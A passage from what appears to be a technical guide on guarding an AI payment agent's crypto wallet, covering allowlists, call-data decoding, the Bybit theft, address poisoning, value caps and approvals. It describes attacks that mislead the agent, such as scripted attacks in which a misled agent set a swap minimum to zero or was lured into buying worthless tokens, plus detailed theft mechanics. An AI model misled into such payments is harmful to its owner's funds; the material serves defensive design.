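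The owner can then list the functions the agent may call on each contract. The agent needs `transfer` to pay suppliers and `approve` to let the exchange withdraw USDC. It does not need `transferFrom`, which moves tokens under an existing approval, or `permit`, which turns a signed message into an approval. Each function rule must apply to a specific contract, because anyone can write a contract with a function called `transfer` that does something else. The thief's payment still passes because it is an ordinary `transfer` call on the real USDC contract.

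Rules about a function's arguments stop the theft. The most important arguments to restrict are the recipient of a payment, the token a swap buys, and the spender who receives an approval. If the guard allows `transfer` calls only to the five suppliers, it rejects a transfer to the thief's address.

The remaining rule concerns the call type, which is whether the wallet calls another contract in the ordinary way or runs that contract's code as if it were the wallet's own. This rule matters mainly for smart-contract wallets.

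Products differ in how many of these rules they support. Circle's contract and recipient lists match only addresses, so an owner can't use them to restrict which functions an agent calls or which token a swap may buy. An owner who wants those rules has to enforce them elsewhere.

### Decoding one payment

The call data of the agent's 4,000 USDC payment is 68 bytes long. Here it is with an invented address for the supplier:

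| Bytes | Contents in hexadecimal | Meaning | Guard's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | a9059cbb | The function `transfer` | Does the list permit it on this contract? |
| 5–16 | 24 zeros | Padding | Are they all zero? |
| 17–36 | 7c3e91a4d05b28f6e1379ac84d2f60b5e83a1f92 | The payee | Is it one of the five suppliers? |
| 37–68 | 56 zeros, then ee6b2800 | 4,000,000,000 millionths of a USDC | Is it within the value caps? |

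The payee appears only in bytes 17 to 36. The transaction's recipient field holds the address of the USDC contract, so a guard that checked only that field against a list of allowed addresses would let the agent pay anyone. Adding the suppliers to the list would not help. The agent could then send them ETH, which they haven't asked for, and its USDC payments would still pass whoever the payee was.

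Some arguments have no fixed position. A list of tokens, for example, sits later in the call data, and the contract uses a number called an offset to find where it starts. An attacker could put a permitted token in the usual place and point the offset at a different one. The guard must therefore follow the offsets as the contract does. It can then re-encode the values it has read and refuse the transaction if the result differs from the original. This check also catches extra bytes at the end, but it blocks harmless transactions from applications that append a short tag to identify themselves.

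### The example agent's full list

Suppose that the exchange works like the second version of Uniswap, a large exchange run by smart contracts. Its function `swapExactTokensForETH` takes the amount to sell, the least ETH to accept in return, the path of tokens to trade through, the address that will receive the ETH, and a deadline. The agent's list then has three entries:

| Contract | Function | Required arguments | ETH attached | Call type |
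|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | `transfer` | Recipient is one of the five suppliers' full addresses | 0 | Ordinary |
| USDC | `approve` | Spender is the exchange contract | 0 | Ordinary |
| Exchange | `swapExactTokensForETH` | Path is USDC, then WETH; recipient is the company's own wallet | 0 | Ordinary |

The entries apply only on Ethereum, because the same address on another blockchain may hold a different contract. The guard's value check covers amounts, including the size of the approval.

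The guard refuses everything else, including contract creation and plain payments of ETH. No entry lets the agent attach ETH to a call, so the wallet's 4 ETH can leave only as transaction fees.

The guard also has to block the agent from signing messages, since a signed message authorizing a USDC transfer or approval would bypass every restriction in the table. Zhang and colleagues describe payment systems in which an agent signs a transfer off the blockchain and a third party, called a facilitator, submits it and may cover the fee. The example agent couldn't pay a service that accepted only this kind of payment.

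### Calls inside other calls

A single transaction can carry several calls. Many contracts have a batch function, often named `multicall`, that takes a list of encoded calls and runs them in order. For example, a swap from USDC to ETH on Uniswap v3 typically uses a batch in which one call swaps the USDC for WETH and another unwraps the WETH and sends the ETH to a specified address.

A guard that checked only the outer function would permit the batch no matter which address received the ETH. The guard has to decode every inner call, including any batch inside the batch, and refuse the whole transaction if any call breaks a rule. Sometimes it also has to consider the calls together. In the Uniswap batch, the swap leaves the WETH with the exchange contract, where a stranger could collect it, so the swap is safe only if the same transaction contains the call that sends the ETH to the wallet.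 The example list avoids this work by permitting no batches, so the agent has to send an approval and a swap as two transactions, which costs a little more in fees.

Decoding shows only the calls in the call data. A contract can make further calls while it runs, as the exchange does when it withdraws USDC from the wallet. The guard must simulate the transaction to detect those calls.

Delegatecall is riskier than an ordinary nested call. When a wallet contract makes an ordinary call, the called contract's code runs on its own storage and balances. With delegatecall, the wallet runs that code on the wallet's storage and with the wallet's authority, so hostile code can change the wallet's settings or send away all its assets.

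A rule against all delegatecalls also blocks legitimate ones. Safe, a popular smart-contract wallet, uses delegatecall to run batches of calls through a helper contract. The owner can make an exception for one helper whose code cannot change, provided the guard still decodes each call in the batch.

The company's ordinary account cannot make a delegatecall, but giving it contract code through the Pectra transaction type carries a similar risk. The owner authorises the change with a separate signature that someone else can submit, so the guard must block that signature as well as the transaction.

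If the guard cannot decode the call data, it can still check which contract the agent is calling, but it cannot apply rules about functions or arguments. It should refuse the transaction even when the contract is on the allowlist. Otherwise an attacker could avoid those rules by using a function the guard cannot decode. This will frustrate owners whose agents often try new services, because somebody has to add a description of each contract's functions before the agent can use it.

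### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ETH, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. No AI agent was involved. Bybit kept the money in a Safe wallet that required three people's signatures, and three people signed the thieves' transaction.

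*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what Bybit's signers signed. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to add code to Safe's website. According to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, the security firm Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems.

The added code behaved normally for other customers. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transaction from this wallet, the code saved a copy, replaced the destination, call data and call type, and sent the altered version for signing. It then restored the original details alongside the new signature. Rivas and colleagues infer that the other signers saw the intended transfer on the website. Their hardware wallets, the devices that hold signing keys, would have displayed the raw fields or, on models that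 don't support structured messages, nothing a person could check. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* reports that one signer admitted he "didn't check fully" what his device displayed.

The altered call data started with a9059cbb, the code for `transfer`, followed by an address and an amount of zero, so it looked like a transfer of no tokens. But it called a contract belonging to the attackers, whose `transfer` function only wrote the address into the first slot of storage. Because the call type was 1, for delegatecall, this changed the first slot of Bybit's wallet, whereas an ordinary call would have changed the attackers' own contract.

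That slot told the wallet which code to run. After the change, the wallet ran a contract that the attackers had prepared, with functions called `sweepETH` and `sweepERC20`, which could move the funds without the usual signatures, as Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* explains. Several simple rules would have refused the call, though not all of them:

| Rule | What the signers approved | Result |
|---|---|---|
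| Function is `transfer` | a9059cbb | Pass |
| Value is below a cap | Zero tokens and zero ETH | Pass |
| Contract is on the list | A contract belonging to the attackers | Refuse |
| Recipient is on the list | The address of the attackers' replacement code | Refuse |
| Call type is ordinary | 1, delegatecall | Refuse |

The call-type rule would also have blocked a transaction that Bybit intended to make. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a similar delegatecall on purpose that January, to move a token called mETH. That earlier call may have made the malicious one look familiar. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet contract, limited to transfers of ETH and tokens, with no delegatecall to arbitrary contracts.

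They also say that an internal service checking transactions against a policy might have prevented the theft. The service would have had to check the exact data sent to the signing devices, because the website displayed something else. It would also have had to act before the last signature. After that, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves, and the wallet accepted it because the signatures were valid.

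### Worthless tokens and diverted proceeds

Even a correct list can permit harmful transactions. Suppose the third entry in the example let the agent use the exchange but didn't restrict the tokens. An attacker could create a worthless token, offer it for sale on the exchange, and persuade the agent to spend 50,000 USDC on it. The contract and function would both be on the list, and the tokens would arrive in the company's wallet.

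Counterfeit tokens are common. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, cite earlier research that identified about 10,000 on Uniswap, half of all the tokens there at the time. Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, collected 55,064 tokens that imitate the 100 largest genuine ones, including 6,106 that imitate USDC.

The tighter rule lists the tokens the agent may buy, as the example does by fixing the path. The list must use contract addresses, because a token's creator can choose any name and symbol. Tsuchiya and colleagues found at least 740 fakes that spell USDT or USDC with substitute characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. The rule blocks every purchase of an unlisted token, which is no loss to the example company. Fixing the path also stops the agent from trading through a third token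 when that would get a better price.

The exchange function also takes a recipient argument, so an otherwise fair swap can deliver the ETH to a stranger. An owner who thinks of the exchange only as a place to trade may overlook this. The guard should accept only the wallet's own address as the recipient. The agent then can't swap and pay in one step. To pay a bill in ETH out of its USDC, for example, it has to receive the ETH first and send it in a second transaction, which would need another entry on the list.

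### Contracts whose code can change

An allowlist entry names an address, but the code that runs when someone calls that address may change. Many contracts are proxies, which pass every call to a second contract whose address they keep in storage, as Hacken's *Bybit Hack* explains for Safe wallets. Anyone who can change that stored address can replace all the code while the proxy's address stays the same.

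The Bybit attackers replaced the code behind a proxy contract to steal funds, but developers routinely do the same to fix bugs and add features. The USDC contract, for example, is a proxy that Circle can upgrade. If a listed contract's developer loses control of the upgrade key, a thief could install a version that misuses the approvals users have granted it, and the agent's next call to the contract would still pass every rule on the list.

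When adding an entry, the owner can have the guard record the address of the second contract and check before each signature that it hasn't changed. If it has, the guard refuses to sign until a person has looked at the new code. This also stops work after an ordinary upgrade. If Circle upgraded USDC on a Friday night, the company couldn't pay any of its five suppliers until somebody reviewed the change. The check also misses changes in other contracts that the listed one relies on, and upgrades that happen after the check but before the transaction runs.

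A stricter owner could allow only contracts whose code nobody can change, such as Uniswap v2. This would rule out USDC and many other services a business might want.

### A real supplier with a false invoice

Destination rules don't block a payment to a permitted supplier that bills for work it never did. Some automated payment systems also let the payee set the payment terms. In x402, a protocol for paying for web services, the service answers an agent's request with its terms, including the token, the amount and the recipient's address, and the agent attaches a payment that meets them. Zhang and colleagues call this problem "weak intent binding", meaning that little ties a payment to what the agent's owner wanted to buy.

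One proposed remedy is to record on the blockchain a proof of what the user authorised, so that others can check a payment against those terms. This would show whether an agent had paid more than the user agreed to, but not whether the supplier had done the work.

To check that, the guard can require each payment to match an order and a record of delivery in the company's accounting system. The agent then couldn't pay for an urgent repair that a manager had ordered by phone, or an invoice with a legitimate price increase, until someone updated the records. Many companies already apply this rule to their human staff.

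A false invoice may also come with a new payment address. The guard will block payment to that address, so the attacker will then try to get it added to the list of approved recipients.

### Look-alike addresses

An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, but many wallets and websites display only the first and last few. In an attack called address poisoning, the attacker generates an address with the same first and last few digits as a real payee's and plants it in the payer's transaction history, hoping the payer will copy it by mistake.

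Tsuchiya and colleagues, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, measured this on Ethereum and on Binance Smart Chain, a cheaper network that works in much the same way. They searched for cases in which a wallet that had just sent a major dollar token soon had contact with an address resembling the recipient's. Between July 2022 and June 2024 they found:

| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
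| Poisoning attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Wallets targeted | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Payments to attackers | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Total loss | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median loss | $2,160 | $85 |

About one in 10,000 attempts on Ethereum succeeded. Most of the large groups still made a profit, because an attempt cost about a dollar and one payment brought in as much as $20 million. The total is a lower bound, since the researchers counted only losses in a few dollar-pegged tokens. Dau and colleagues, who included ETH and the 100 largest tokens, found 4,209 losses worth about $166 million on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025. A single theft of about $70 million accounts for much of the difference.

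Attackers have three ways to plant a look-alike address in a victim's transaction history. They can send the victim a tiny amount of a real token. They can also record a transfer of zero tokens from the victim to the look-alike, because popular token contracts let anyone do this without the victim's signature. Or they can create a counterfeit token whose contract logs a fake transfer from the victim to the look-alike, matching the exact amount the real payee just received. In the last two cases, the victim appears to have paid the look-alike before. An agent that looks up last month's payment to find a supplier's address could be fooled as easily as a person.

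Matching a few digits of an address is cheap. An attacker who wants to match d digits of any one of r addresses needs about 16ᵈ/r tries on average. Tsuchiya and colleagues measured about 516 million tries per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, matching ten digits of one supplier's address would take about 35 minutes and cost about $1.50 at the rental price they use. One group matched 20 digits of one of roughly a million addresses, which the researchers estimate cost at most $1.7 million in computing. Nobody could match all 40 digits, so a guard that compares complete addresses will refuse every look-alike unless someone has put one on the list.

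The attacks have continued since the study. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted 1,635 people who sent money to look-alike addresses on Ethereum in a more recent twelve-month period. The largest loss was a single payment of $50 million. On 30 January 2026, another wallet owner sent 4,556 ETH ($12.4 million) to an address that resembled that of a partner they had not paid in ETH since 2021. The attacker had been planting fake transfers in that wallet's history for almost a year.

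Blockaid's *Address Poisoning* reports that one attacker's contract made about 3 million tiny transfers for $5,175 in total, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, but the figure comes from another firm, Coin Metrics.

### Changing and reviewing the list

A wrong address on the allowlist is worse than a single mistaken payment, because the agent will use it for every invoice from that supplier. Tsuchiya and colleagues recorded a victim who sent 1.999 million USDC to an attacker and then another 2 million within ten blocks. The company should never copy an address from a transaction history or a block explorer. The supplier should provide it directly, and the person who confirms it by phone should check all 40 digits, including the middle ones.

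Before accepting a new entry, software should compare its address with every existing entry and every address the wallet has dealt with. Tsuchiya and colleagues treated two addresses as suspiciously similar if they shared at least the first three and last four digits. Two unrelated addresses match that closely about once in 268 million comparisons, so a small company can reject such entries automatically and expect almost no false alarms. The list should also store addresses rather than the readable names some services attach to them, because a name can expire and pass to someone else.

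Many people send a small test payment to a new address first. This is useful if the supplier confirms by phone that the money arrived, but it can attract an attack. Blockaid says attackers now run bots that look for test payments. In the $70 million theft, the victim had sent 0.05 ETH to the right address, possibly as a test. A few minutes later, a look-alike address with the same first four and last six digits appeared in the wallet's history. About an hour after that, the victim sent it 1,155 WBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin. After a successful test, the agent should take the address from the allowlist entry that the supplier confirmed.

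For a new contract, a reviewer should instead ask for published source code, which most attackers don't provide. Tsuchiya and colleagues found source code for only 7 of the 6,280 Ethereum tokens they had classed as counterfeit, and some of those 7 turned out to be genuine. Published code doesn't prove that a contract is legitimate, but without it nobody can easily tell what the contract's functions do.

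Circle sends the one-time code for a policy change to the email address used for the agent's session. The example agent reads invoices by email, so the company has to use a different mailbox for those codes.

Every few months, someone should remove any suppliers the company no longer uses from the list. They should also read the log of refused transactions, because Cobo points out that repeated attempts to manipulate the agent will be visible there. Algithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" that would make such decisions easier to audit. Even without a standard, the guard can record which version of the list it applied to each transaction, so the company can find every payment made under an entry that later proves wrong.

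Deleting an exchange's contract from the list does not cancel any approval the contract already holds. The owner should first have the wallet set that approval to zero, and delete the entry only after that transaction has succeeded.

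## Capping the value that can leave

An allowlist controls where money goes but not how much. The example agent could misread an invoice for 4,000 USDC as 40,000, and the payment would pass every destination rule because it goes to the right supplier. The guard therefore needs value caps, which limit how much may leave the wallet in one transaction or over a period. The owner has to decide what counts toward the caps before setting the amounts, because a cap on transfers alone misses several other ways to lose money.

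### The worst-case outflow

The quantity to cap is the most that a transaction could cost the wallet, in dollars:

worst-case outflow = ETH sent + tokens sent + new approvals + amounts authorised by signed messages + maximum fee − value certain to come back

Approvals count toward the cap, even though granting one moves no tokens, because the spender can withdraw the tokens at any later time. The maximum fee for the 4,000 USDC payment was $5.

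Value is certain to come back only if the same transaction either delivers it to the wallet or fails. The exchange function `swapExactTokensForETH` meets this condition because the exchange contract cancels the swap if it can't deliver the minimum ETH specified in the call data. The guard can subtract this minimum from the value leaving the wallet, but not the exchange's quote, which is only a forecast.

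| Proposal | Could leave | Maximum fee | Certain to come back | Worst-case outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier 4,000 USDC | $4,000 | $5 | $0 | $4,005 |
| Approve the exchange to withdraw 500 USDC | $500 | $5 | $0 | $505 |
| Swap 500 USDC for at least 0.198 ETH | $500 | $10 | $495 | $15 |
| Swap 500 USDC with a minimum of zero | $500 | $10 | $0 | $510 |

The approval and the swap involve the same 500 USDC, so the guard shouldn't count it twice. It can reserve $500 of the cap while the approval is outstanding, then replace that with the swap's actual cost once the swap succeeds. Circle uses a simpler method that counts the approval in full when the agent submits it and doesn't count the swap, so a legitimate $500 swap uses $500 of the cap.

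The agent sets the minimum itself, so the guard can't assume the value is sensible. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a guard against scripted attacks. In several of these attacks, the misled agent had set the minimum to zero.

Some legitimate transactions return nothing immediately. A bridge, for example, takes tokens on one blockchain and releases them later on another. Ghosh's guard blocks both genuine and fake bridges, so an owner who needs to use one has to authorise the outflow explicitly, as they would for a payment to a supplier.

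Ghosh also separates payments from losses. His guard measures what he calls unexplained loss:

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

Here Δₐ is the change in the wallet's balance of asset a, pₐ is the asset's price, and πₐ is the amount that reached a listed payee as a payment. When the agent pays a supplier 4,000 USDC, Δ is −4,000 and π is 4,000, so L is zero, and a separate cap for that payee limits the payment. When the agent swaps 500 USDC for 0.198 ETH, L is $5. In his tests, Ghosh capped the loss at $25 plus 3% of the value sent out other than as payments, with a maximum of $5,000 per session.

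The example company should copy this separation. It pays its suppliers about $10,000 a month, so a single monthly cap on everything would have to be at least that high, which would let the agent lose $10,000 on bad swaps. A separate cap on trading losses can be as low as $50.

### Whole numbers and decimal places

Every token has a smallest unit, and its contract stores amounts as whole numbers of that unit. The smallest unit of USDC is one millionth of a USDC, and the smallest unit of ETH is a wei, of which there are 10¹⁸ in one ETH. A guard that uses the wrong number of decimal places will misjudge every amount. If it assumed eighteen places for USDC instead of six, it would read a transfer of the wallet's entire 50,000 USDC as 0.00000005 USDC, which is below any cap. If it assumed six places for an eighteen-place token, it would read amounts as a trillion times too large and refuse every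 payment, so someone would soon notice the error.

The owner should record the number of decimal places when adding a token to the allowlist and check it against the token's contract. The guard can then store each token's cap in the smallest unit, for example 5,000,000,000 for 5,000 USDC, and compare it with the transaction amount as whole numbers. It needs a number type that can hold large integers exactly, because the default type in many programming languages is exact only up to 2⁵³, which in wei is less than 0.01 ETH. Where the guard can't avoid rounding, as when it converts to dollars, it should round outgoing amounts up and incoming amounts down.

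An agent can also make a unit error before it encodes anything. An invoice for "4.000 USDC" means four thousand to a German reader and four to an American one. The guard can't determine which amount the supplier meant, but a cap limits the loss if the agent misreads it.

### Prices, and tokens without one

A cap on USDC payments alone can be set in USDC, but a cap that covers both USDC and ETH needs a price to convert between them, from a source that neither the agent nor the other party to the trade can influence. The current price on a single exchange is a poor choice because anyone with enough money can push it up or down for a few seconds with a large trade. An oracle, a service that publishes prices to blockchain software, is safer if it combines prices from several markets. The guard could also check two sources and refuse to sign when their prices differ by more than a few per cent.

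Even a good price is slightly uncertain. Ghosh's guard allows for an error of 0.5% in either direction and requires the transaction to satisfy the policy at every price in that range. For the 500 USDC swap, the worst combination is USDC at $1.005 and ETH at $2,487.50, which raises the loss from $5 to almost $10. This margin also caused the guard to block three harmless swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000. They would have cost 2.2% to 2.6%, within the 3% allowance, but their worst case over the price range exceeded it.

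An outdated price can let too much value leave. If ETH had risen to $3,000 and the guard still used $2,500, a $1,000 cap would allow 0.4 ETH to leave, worth $1,200. The guard should check when the source last updated the price and refuse to rely on an old one. A second cap, set in ETH, would limit how much ETH could leave regardless of its price. Outdated prices can also block honest trades. Ghosh ran 200 harmless transactions through his guard in five sessions. It passed 183 when simulated traders kept the exchanges' prices close to the guard's fixed price, but only 155 when they didn't.

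Some tokens have no reliable price. If the guard treats a missing price as zero, the agent can send any amount of the token without reaching a value cap. Ghosh's guard refuses every transaction that moves an unpriced token into or out of the wallet. A looser policy caps the quantity instead, for example at 100,000 tokens per transaction. Under either policy, the owner has to account for tokens the agent was never supposed to hold, because strangers can send tokens to any wallet.

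### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 20 February 2026 the developer Nik Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, Solana's native currency. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he wanted it to become a millionaire. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money on X.

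Two days later a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, saying his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens. It then posted that it had been trying to send four dollars, although the user had asked for 4 SOL.

ForkLog (2026) reports one of two explanations. An X user called Branch suggested that the intended transfer was 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and that the agent sent a thousand times as many because it misread a raw response from another program.

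Pash, writing as pashpashpash, blamed the agent's lost memory in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Its session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent recovered its habits by reading its old conversations, but not the information that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth for the beggar, checked its balance only after the purchase, and treated all 52 million tokens as what it had just bought.

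Pash's explanation fits the facts better because it accounts for the agent sending everything it had. Under Branch's theory, the intended gift must have happened to be exactly a thousandth of the holding. The token must also have had three decimal places, which is unusual, because only then does mistaking smallest units for whole tokens multiply an amount by 1,000. But Pash is the only source for what the agent's logs contained.

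A guard wouldn't need to know which explanation is right. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes of this case that software can check a cap or a recipient rule against a record of the payment without establishing what the agent intended.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them, SolanaFloor at $441,000, and Pash at $450,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, because there were few buyers and his own selling pushed the price down. The price later recovered, and SolanaFloor valued the same quantity at almost $550,000. Estimates for the DRB tokens taken from Grok's wallet also range from about $150,000 to $200,000.

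The guard should count outgoing tokens at the higher, quoted value, since the worst result is that a person has to review a harmless transfer. It should count incoming tokens at what the wallet could sell them for, which may be close to nothing.

Here is how several possible caps would have treated the gift the agent intended and the transfer it made:

| Cap per transaction | Intended gift, about $300 | Actual transfer |
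|---|---|---|
| $500, with LOBSTAR priced | Pass | Refuse, even at $40,000 |
| $500, with unpriced tokens counted as zero | Pass | Pass |
| $500, covering SOL only | Pass | Pass |
| 100,000 LOBSTAR | Pass | Refuse |
| 1% of the wallet's LOBSTAR | Pass | Refuse, at 100% |

A developer could realistically make the mistake of capping only the main currency, and Circle's caps have a similar gap. An allowlist of recipients would have stopped the transfer, but also the gifts of money to strangers that Pash was happy for the agent to make.

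Capping transfers at a share of the holding is attractive here because it requires no token price and adjusts automatically when strangers deposit tokens. But an agent that sent 1% of its remaining balance each time would give away half its original balance in 69 transfers, so the guard should compare the day's total transfers with the balance at the start of the day. The cap would also block a $300 gift if that were the agent's entire LOBSTAR holding.

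A percentage cap suits the example company's USDC less well. A 10% cap would allow a payment of 5,000 USDC while the wallet held 50,000, but only 3,000 once the balance had fallen to 30,000, and the guard would then block payment of the next 4,000 USDC invoice. The company should use a percentage cap only for tokens it doesn't expect the agent to send.

### Repeated, late and simultaneous payments

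A cap on each transaction doesn't limit how many transactions the agent makes. Under a $5,000 cap, an agent stuck in a loop could make ten payments of $4,900 and leave the company with $1,000 of its USDC. Zhang and colleagues note that a series of individually valid payments can exceed what the owner intended through repetition, splitting or timing, and that several agents could divide the payments among themselves.

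Ghosh's $25 allowance has the same weakness. An agent could repeatedly lose all of a $25 swap without breaking the single-transaction rule. Only the $5,000 session budget would stop the losses, after 200 swaps. The session budget also stopped the slow drain that Ghosh tested. But each new session starts with a new budget, so an attacker who can wait for several sessions can take more.

The guard therefore has to keep totals over time, which are easy to get wrong. If a smaller wallet has a cap of $1,000 a day and the total resets at midnight, the agent can send $1,000 at 23:58 and another $1,000 at 00:01, so $2,000 leaves in three minutes. A rolling cap prevents this by adding up the payments from the previous 24 hours at each request. At 00:01 the total is still $1,000, so the guard refuses the second payment. This requires the guard to store the time and amount of each payment from the past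 24 hours.

Payments requested at the same time can also exceed the cap. Suppose the wallet has a $1,000 daily cap and has spent nothing today. If the agent submits two $600 payments together and the guard checks them in parallel, each check counts only its own $600. The guard approves both, and $1,200 leaves the wallet.

*APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, blocks a request if it would push the day's spending over the budget. It counts only settled or consumed payments as spending, so a guard using this rule needs another way to account for payments still in progress.

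The guard can prevent this by checking the total and reserving the payment amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. Once the first payment has reserved $600, the guard refuses the second because another $600 would exceed the cap. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested spending with and without reservations on the bills for calling a language model. Three simultaneous requests, each costing 23 units, shared a budget of 60. Without reservations, all three went through in each of 30 trials, spending 69 units. When the program locked the budget, reserved an estimated 31 units per request and refunded the unused part afterwards, none of 30 trials overspent. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often overspending would occur in practice.

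Reserving estimated amounts can block requests that would have fitted within the limit. In Khan's locked version, only one of the three requests went through because two estimates of 31 units exceeded the limit of 60. Two requests would actually have used 46 units. This is less of a problem for supplier payments because the guard knows the amount in advance. Only the fee is uncertain, and the guard can reserve the maximum fee.

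*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a short proof that such a ledger stays within budget. For each payment instruction j, let aⱼ be what the provider actually charges, uⱼ the limit stated in the instruction, and rⱼ the amount reserved. The program reserves at least the limit before it issues the instruction, so uⱼ ≤ rⱼ, and the provider charges no more than the limit, so aⱼ ≤ uⱼ. Total charges therefore can't exceed total reservations, which the program keeps within the budget. This holds at every moment, including halfway through a payment. If a provider may exceed the limit by a small tolerance, the program has to reserve the limit plus that tolerance.

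If the guard crashes after reserving $600 but before signing, the reservation remains, and the agent can spend less than it should until someone clears it. Signing before reserving could instead lose money. Once the guard has signed a payment, it should release the reservation only when the payment can no longer go through, for example because a different transaction with the same nonce is final. When a payment succeeds, the reserved amount counts toward the day's spending.

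All requests that draw on the same money need to count toward one total. Separate daily limits of $1,000 on each of five blockchains would allow $5,000 a day.

A rolling cap still permits unlimited losses if nobody notices the problem. Algithami gives the example of a smart-contract wallet that lets an agent's temporary key spend at most 10 USDC per interval, to a fixed recipient, until the key expires. The expiry is essential because, if the interval were an hour, a key that lasted a year could spend 87,600 USDC. A lifetime cap has a similar effect. Once the agent's total spending under the current policy reaches the cap, the guard stops signing until the owner renews the policy.

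### Approvals and signed messages as spending

*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes how approvals work in tokens that follow ERC-20, Ethereum's usual token standard. The token's contract keeps a table of how much each spender may withdraw from each owner. The owner calls `approve` to set an entry, and the spender can then call `transferFrom` to withdraw tokens until the entry reaches zero. For an unlimited approval, the owner sets the entry to the largest number that fits, 2²⁵⁶ − 1, to avoid having to approve that spender again.

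Unlimited approvals are convenient. Wang and colleagues examined 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited, though that share may have changed since. All 22 applications they tested requested unlimited approval, and only 5 of the 31 application and wallet interfaces they looked at let the user change the amount.

An unlimited approval can lead to a loss long after the user grants it. In 2020 a service called UniCat invited people to deposit UNI tokens for a high return, then used their approvals to take more than $140,000 worth of UNI, including tokens they had never deposited. Approving an honest service can also lead to a loss if its contracts have a flaw. In February 2021 an attacker took over part of Furucombo, a legitimate service with such a flaw, and withdrew more than $15 million that users had approved Furucombo to spend.

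In the example, an unlimited approval for the exchange would move no USDC and cost the company at most $5 in fees that day. If an attacker found a flaw in the exchange a year later, they could withdraw whatever USDC the wallet then held. The guard would not check that withdrawal, because the attacker would send the transaction. It can therefore apply a cap only when the agent requests the approval. It should count the full approved amount, which puts an unlimited approval above any cap. Counting only the current balance would understate the risk, since later deposits would be exposed too.

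The safe rule is to approve the exact amount the next transaction needs. The agent approves 500 USDC, swaps 500 USDC, and the table entry returns to zero. Each swap then needs an extra transaction, which costs at most $5 in the example. Wang and colleagues recommend doing this and spending the tokens soon afterwards, but only 0.2% of the roughly 1.5 million cases they analysed followed this advice.

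The guard should also count approvals differently from payments. A payment drops out of a 24-hour total after a day, but an unused approval remains just as dangerous. The guard should therefore keep counting it until the exchange has used it or the wallet has set it to zero.

Replacing one approval with another also creates a risk that the spender will use both. Suppose the exchange may withdraw 500 USDC and the agent submits a new approval that changes the limit to 700. If the exchange is hostile and watches pending transactions, it could withdraw 500 just before the change and 700 just after it, taking 1,200 in total. The guard can prevent this by refusing a new approval until the old one is zero.

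A new guard has no effect on approvals the wallet granted earlier, so the owner should list them all and set any unneeded ones to zero before starting the agent.

A signed message can write the same table entry without any transaction from the wallet. Ghosh lists these messages as outside his guard's guarantee because they never reach the path it inspects. If an agent has to sign them, the guard should count the full amount when the agent signs and keep counting it until the message is used or becomes invalid. The example agent can't sign messages, so this part of its worst-case outflow is always zero.

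### Choosing the numbers

Caps have to be high enough for the company's normal payments and low enough that it could survive losing that much. The owner can find the size of normal payments in the company's accounts. The owner has to judge how large a loss the company could survive, and should do this before considering what cap would be convenient.

Suppose the five suppliers normally charge 4,000, 2,400, 1,600, 1,200 and 800 USDC a month, or 10,000 in total, and that the agent swaps 500 USDC for ETH about once a month. The owner decides that the company could absorb a loss of $15,000. Adding a quarter to normal use, to allow for variation, gives most of the caps:

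| Cap | Normal use | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | $4,005, the largest invoice plus its maximum fee | $5,000 |
| Per payee, rolling 30 days | $800 to $4,000 | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| All outflow, rolling 24 hours | $6,400, if the two largest invoices fall due together | $8,000 |
| Approvals outstanding | $500 | $500 |
| Trading losses and swap fees, rolling 30 days | About $20 | $50 |
| Lifetime of the policy | About $10,000 a month | $15,000 |

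The per-payee caps add up to $12,500, so an agent could send suppliers at most $2,500 more than usual in 30 days. The company knows these suppliers, so it might get the extra money back.

The lifetime cap equals the bearable loss, not expected normal use, so the agent can never spend more than the company can afford to lose without a person reviewing the results. Normal payments will reach the $15,000 cap after about six weeks. If the owner compares the payments with the invoices every month and then renews the policy, the agent never has to stop. Renewing without making that comparison doesn't protect the company.

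If the company could bear a loss of only $5,000, the same method would require a review about every two weeks. The owner could make reviews less frequent by signing the largest supplier's invoice personally and leaving the agent to pay the rest.

The company could also keep less money in the wallet, which now holds enough USDC for five months of payments. The agent doesn't need access to all of it. If the company kept 15,000 USDC there and the rest in an account with a different key, the balance would limit the loss even if the guard had a bug or a thief copied the agent's key. Someone would have to refill the wallet about once a month.

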